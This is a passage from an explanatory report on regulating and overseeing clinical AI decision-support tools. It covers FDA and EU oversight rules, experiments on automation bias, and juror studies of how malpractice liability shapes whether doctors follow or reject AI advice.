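Software that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, and no explanation of its output can change that. Radiologists can often check a finding the software has marked, but not one it has missed, so there is still good reason to test the software before hospitals use it.

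### Whether seeing the basis prevents over-reliance

The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. The experiments provide little support for this assumption. Image-based explanations did little, if anything, to protect clinicians from the biased model in the respiratory failure experiment, and a list of the patient's features did not help clinicians reject wrong advice about antidepressants. Intensive care doctors spent hardly any longer on a patient when the AI's recommended dose came with an explanation, so clinicians may not review an explanation even when they have time.

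These experiments tested saliency maps and short lists, which are only part of what the FDA asks for. CORA came closer by showing passages from guidelines and a textbook, yet physicians still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. The study had no comparison group without the passages, so they may have made physicians more or less likely to do this. The traffic-light trial had a more encouraging result, but it provided a rating of each recommendation as well as general information about the model's accuracy.

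The statute's wording is also a weakness because it concerns how the developer intends clinicians to use the software. A product could meet that standard even if busy clinicians accept its recommendations without reading them. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability. Such a test could include wrong recommendations and compare how often clinicians switch from a right decision to a wrong one with and without the software's explanation.

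Even so, this information is worth requiring because it lets a hospital judge whether the software suits its patients before anyone uses it. In the earlier calibration example, the new hospital would have had reason to suspect that the displayed risks were too high if it had seen a description of the original patients.

The information also helps investigators establish accountability when a patient is harmed. They can find out whether the software used an outdated guideline, whether a test result was missing, and whether the display showed this to the doctor, even if the clinician didn't spot the error at the bedside. This benefit justifies requiring disclosure, but it is a weaker argument for letting software skip FDA review, since a clearly explained recommendation can still be wrong.

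### A sliding scale for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to rate each function on two scales. The first runs from providing information to acting autonomously, and the second measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The paper distinguishes a risk score from a strongly worded recommendation to act, and a system under continuous supervision from one that acts alone.

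This scale fits the four arrangements for the sepsis patient better than a choice between exempt and regulated software does. It also accounts for how wording can change risk even when the model stays the same. But a scale that lowers its risk rating for supervised software will understate the risk if the supervisor accepts nearly everything, so the FDA would need evidence of how often supervisors catch errors.

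The paper also suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess clinicians, with tests of knowledge and safety followed by evidence from real or realistic care. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA's paper is not even draft guidance, and the agency may adopt none of it.

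### Human oversight in the EU

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

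Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations, so it applies to advice as well as to autonomous action. The oversight needed depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The article doesn't require a clinician to approve each result, so an autonomous eye-screening system could in principle comply if staff were able to monitor its performance and stop it.

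Awareness alone is unlikely to prevent automation bias. Neither a warning about wrong alerts nor a course on AI prevented it in the earlier experiments. Measuring how often users catch the system's errors would give a manufacturer better evidence of effective oversight.

These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply sooner, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk uses that the act lists separately, including emergency patient triage.

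### What jurors think of doctors who reject AI advice

The right to override an AI is less useful if doctors expect to be blamed for overriding it. Some legal scholars predicted the opposite problem, that doctors would be afraid to follow unusual AI advice because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this prediction on US adults in March 2020.

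Each participant read one version of a case in which a doctor was treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI in routine use at the hospital recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

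A doctor who rejected the advice gave the other dose. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, which separates the AI's influence from the dose's. It includes a later version of the experiment from *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, with US and German adults in 2023 and German physicians in 2023 and 2024.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
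|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Five times higher | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Five times higher | Five times higher | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Five times higher | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal gives the highest physician rating as 60.07, an obvious misprint. The confidence interval implies about 6.1.)

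In 2020, the doctor's reasonableness rating was 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether or not it was the standard dose. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice therefore seemed more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against its advice.

By 2023, the AI's support added only 0.42 points to US adults' ratings, and those two doctors received statistically equivalent ratings. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the slightly different wording of the question may have affected their answers. In both years, rejecting unusual advice did not clearly protect the doctor.

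The later study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians also considered it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. But the study had only 248 of them, and when the doctor gave the standard dose, AI advice supporting that dose made no clear difference to how reasonable they judged the decision.

The participants rated a short story, whereas a real jury would hear opposing experts and discuss the case. Tobia and colleagues also note that many more malpractice cases settle than reach a jury, although the likely verdict influences the settlement. They excluded about a third of the people who completed the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but the results held when they included everyone.

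### Missing what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment on keeping AI results on file, also studied how jurors judge radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed.

In every version of the case, the radiologist missed the same bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

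Telling participants about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to one-third if participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people assume that AI is always right unless they are told its error rate. Participants may instead have reasoned that if an AI rarely misses a bleed, this one must have been hard to see.

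The more relevant figure for a radiologist who rejected a correct flag is the share of the AI's flags that are false. If 86 of every 100 flags are false, as in the earlier sepsis example, rejecting one is usually right. A jury that hears only about the correct flag can't know this.

The order in which a radiologist and an AI read a scan may also affect blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about another brain bleed that an AI had flagged but the radiologist missed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% held the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient was harmed in both cases. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect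 radiologists in court, whether or not it improves accuracy.

### How liability can give an adviser control

Doctors who fear blame for disagreeing with an AI may follow it against their own judgement. In the earlier treatment example, the benefit of treating a sick patient was four times the harm of treating a healthy one, so the threshold for treatment was 20%. Suppose the AI flags a patient and the doctor fears a lawsuit for leaving a flagged patient untreated who turns out to be sick. If that fear weighs as much as five times the harm of needless treatment, the doctor's threshold becomes

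1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%

The doctor will then treat flagged patients whose risk is 15%, although they would be better off untreated on average.

A hospital might not detect this pressure from its accuracy figures. The clinician in the first worked example accepts 60% of the AI's useful corrections and 30% of its harmful ones. If fear of liability raises both rates to 90%, the AI decides nearly every disputed case, although it is still officially an adviser. The clinician's accuracy hardly changes, from 84.4% to 84.0%, but the clinician keeps a right answer despite bad advice in only 1.1 of every 100 cases, down from 7.9.

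No experiment has traced how jurors' opinions affect doctors' decisions and, through them, patients' outcomes. The closest is Bernstein and colleagues' small study of keeping AI results on file, in which radiologists faced no real legal risk. Doctors can also be liable for following wrong advice, which gives them a reason to check it.

Actual legal claims involving clinical AI are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

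US provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable for errors a doctor cannot detect. But if developers took responsibility for harm from wrong advice while doctors remained liable for rejecting right advice, following the AI would be the safer choice for doctors even more often.

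Doctors would also need protection when they disagree with the AI for good reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports having clinicians record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than that the system produced it. The requirement needs to cover acceptance too, because doctors who have to justify only disagreement have one more reason to agree.
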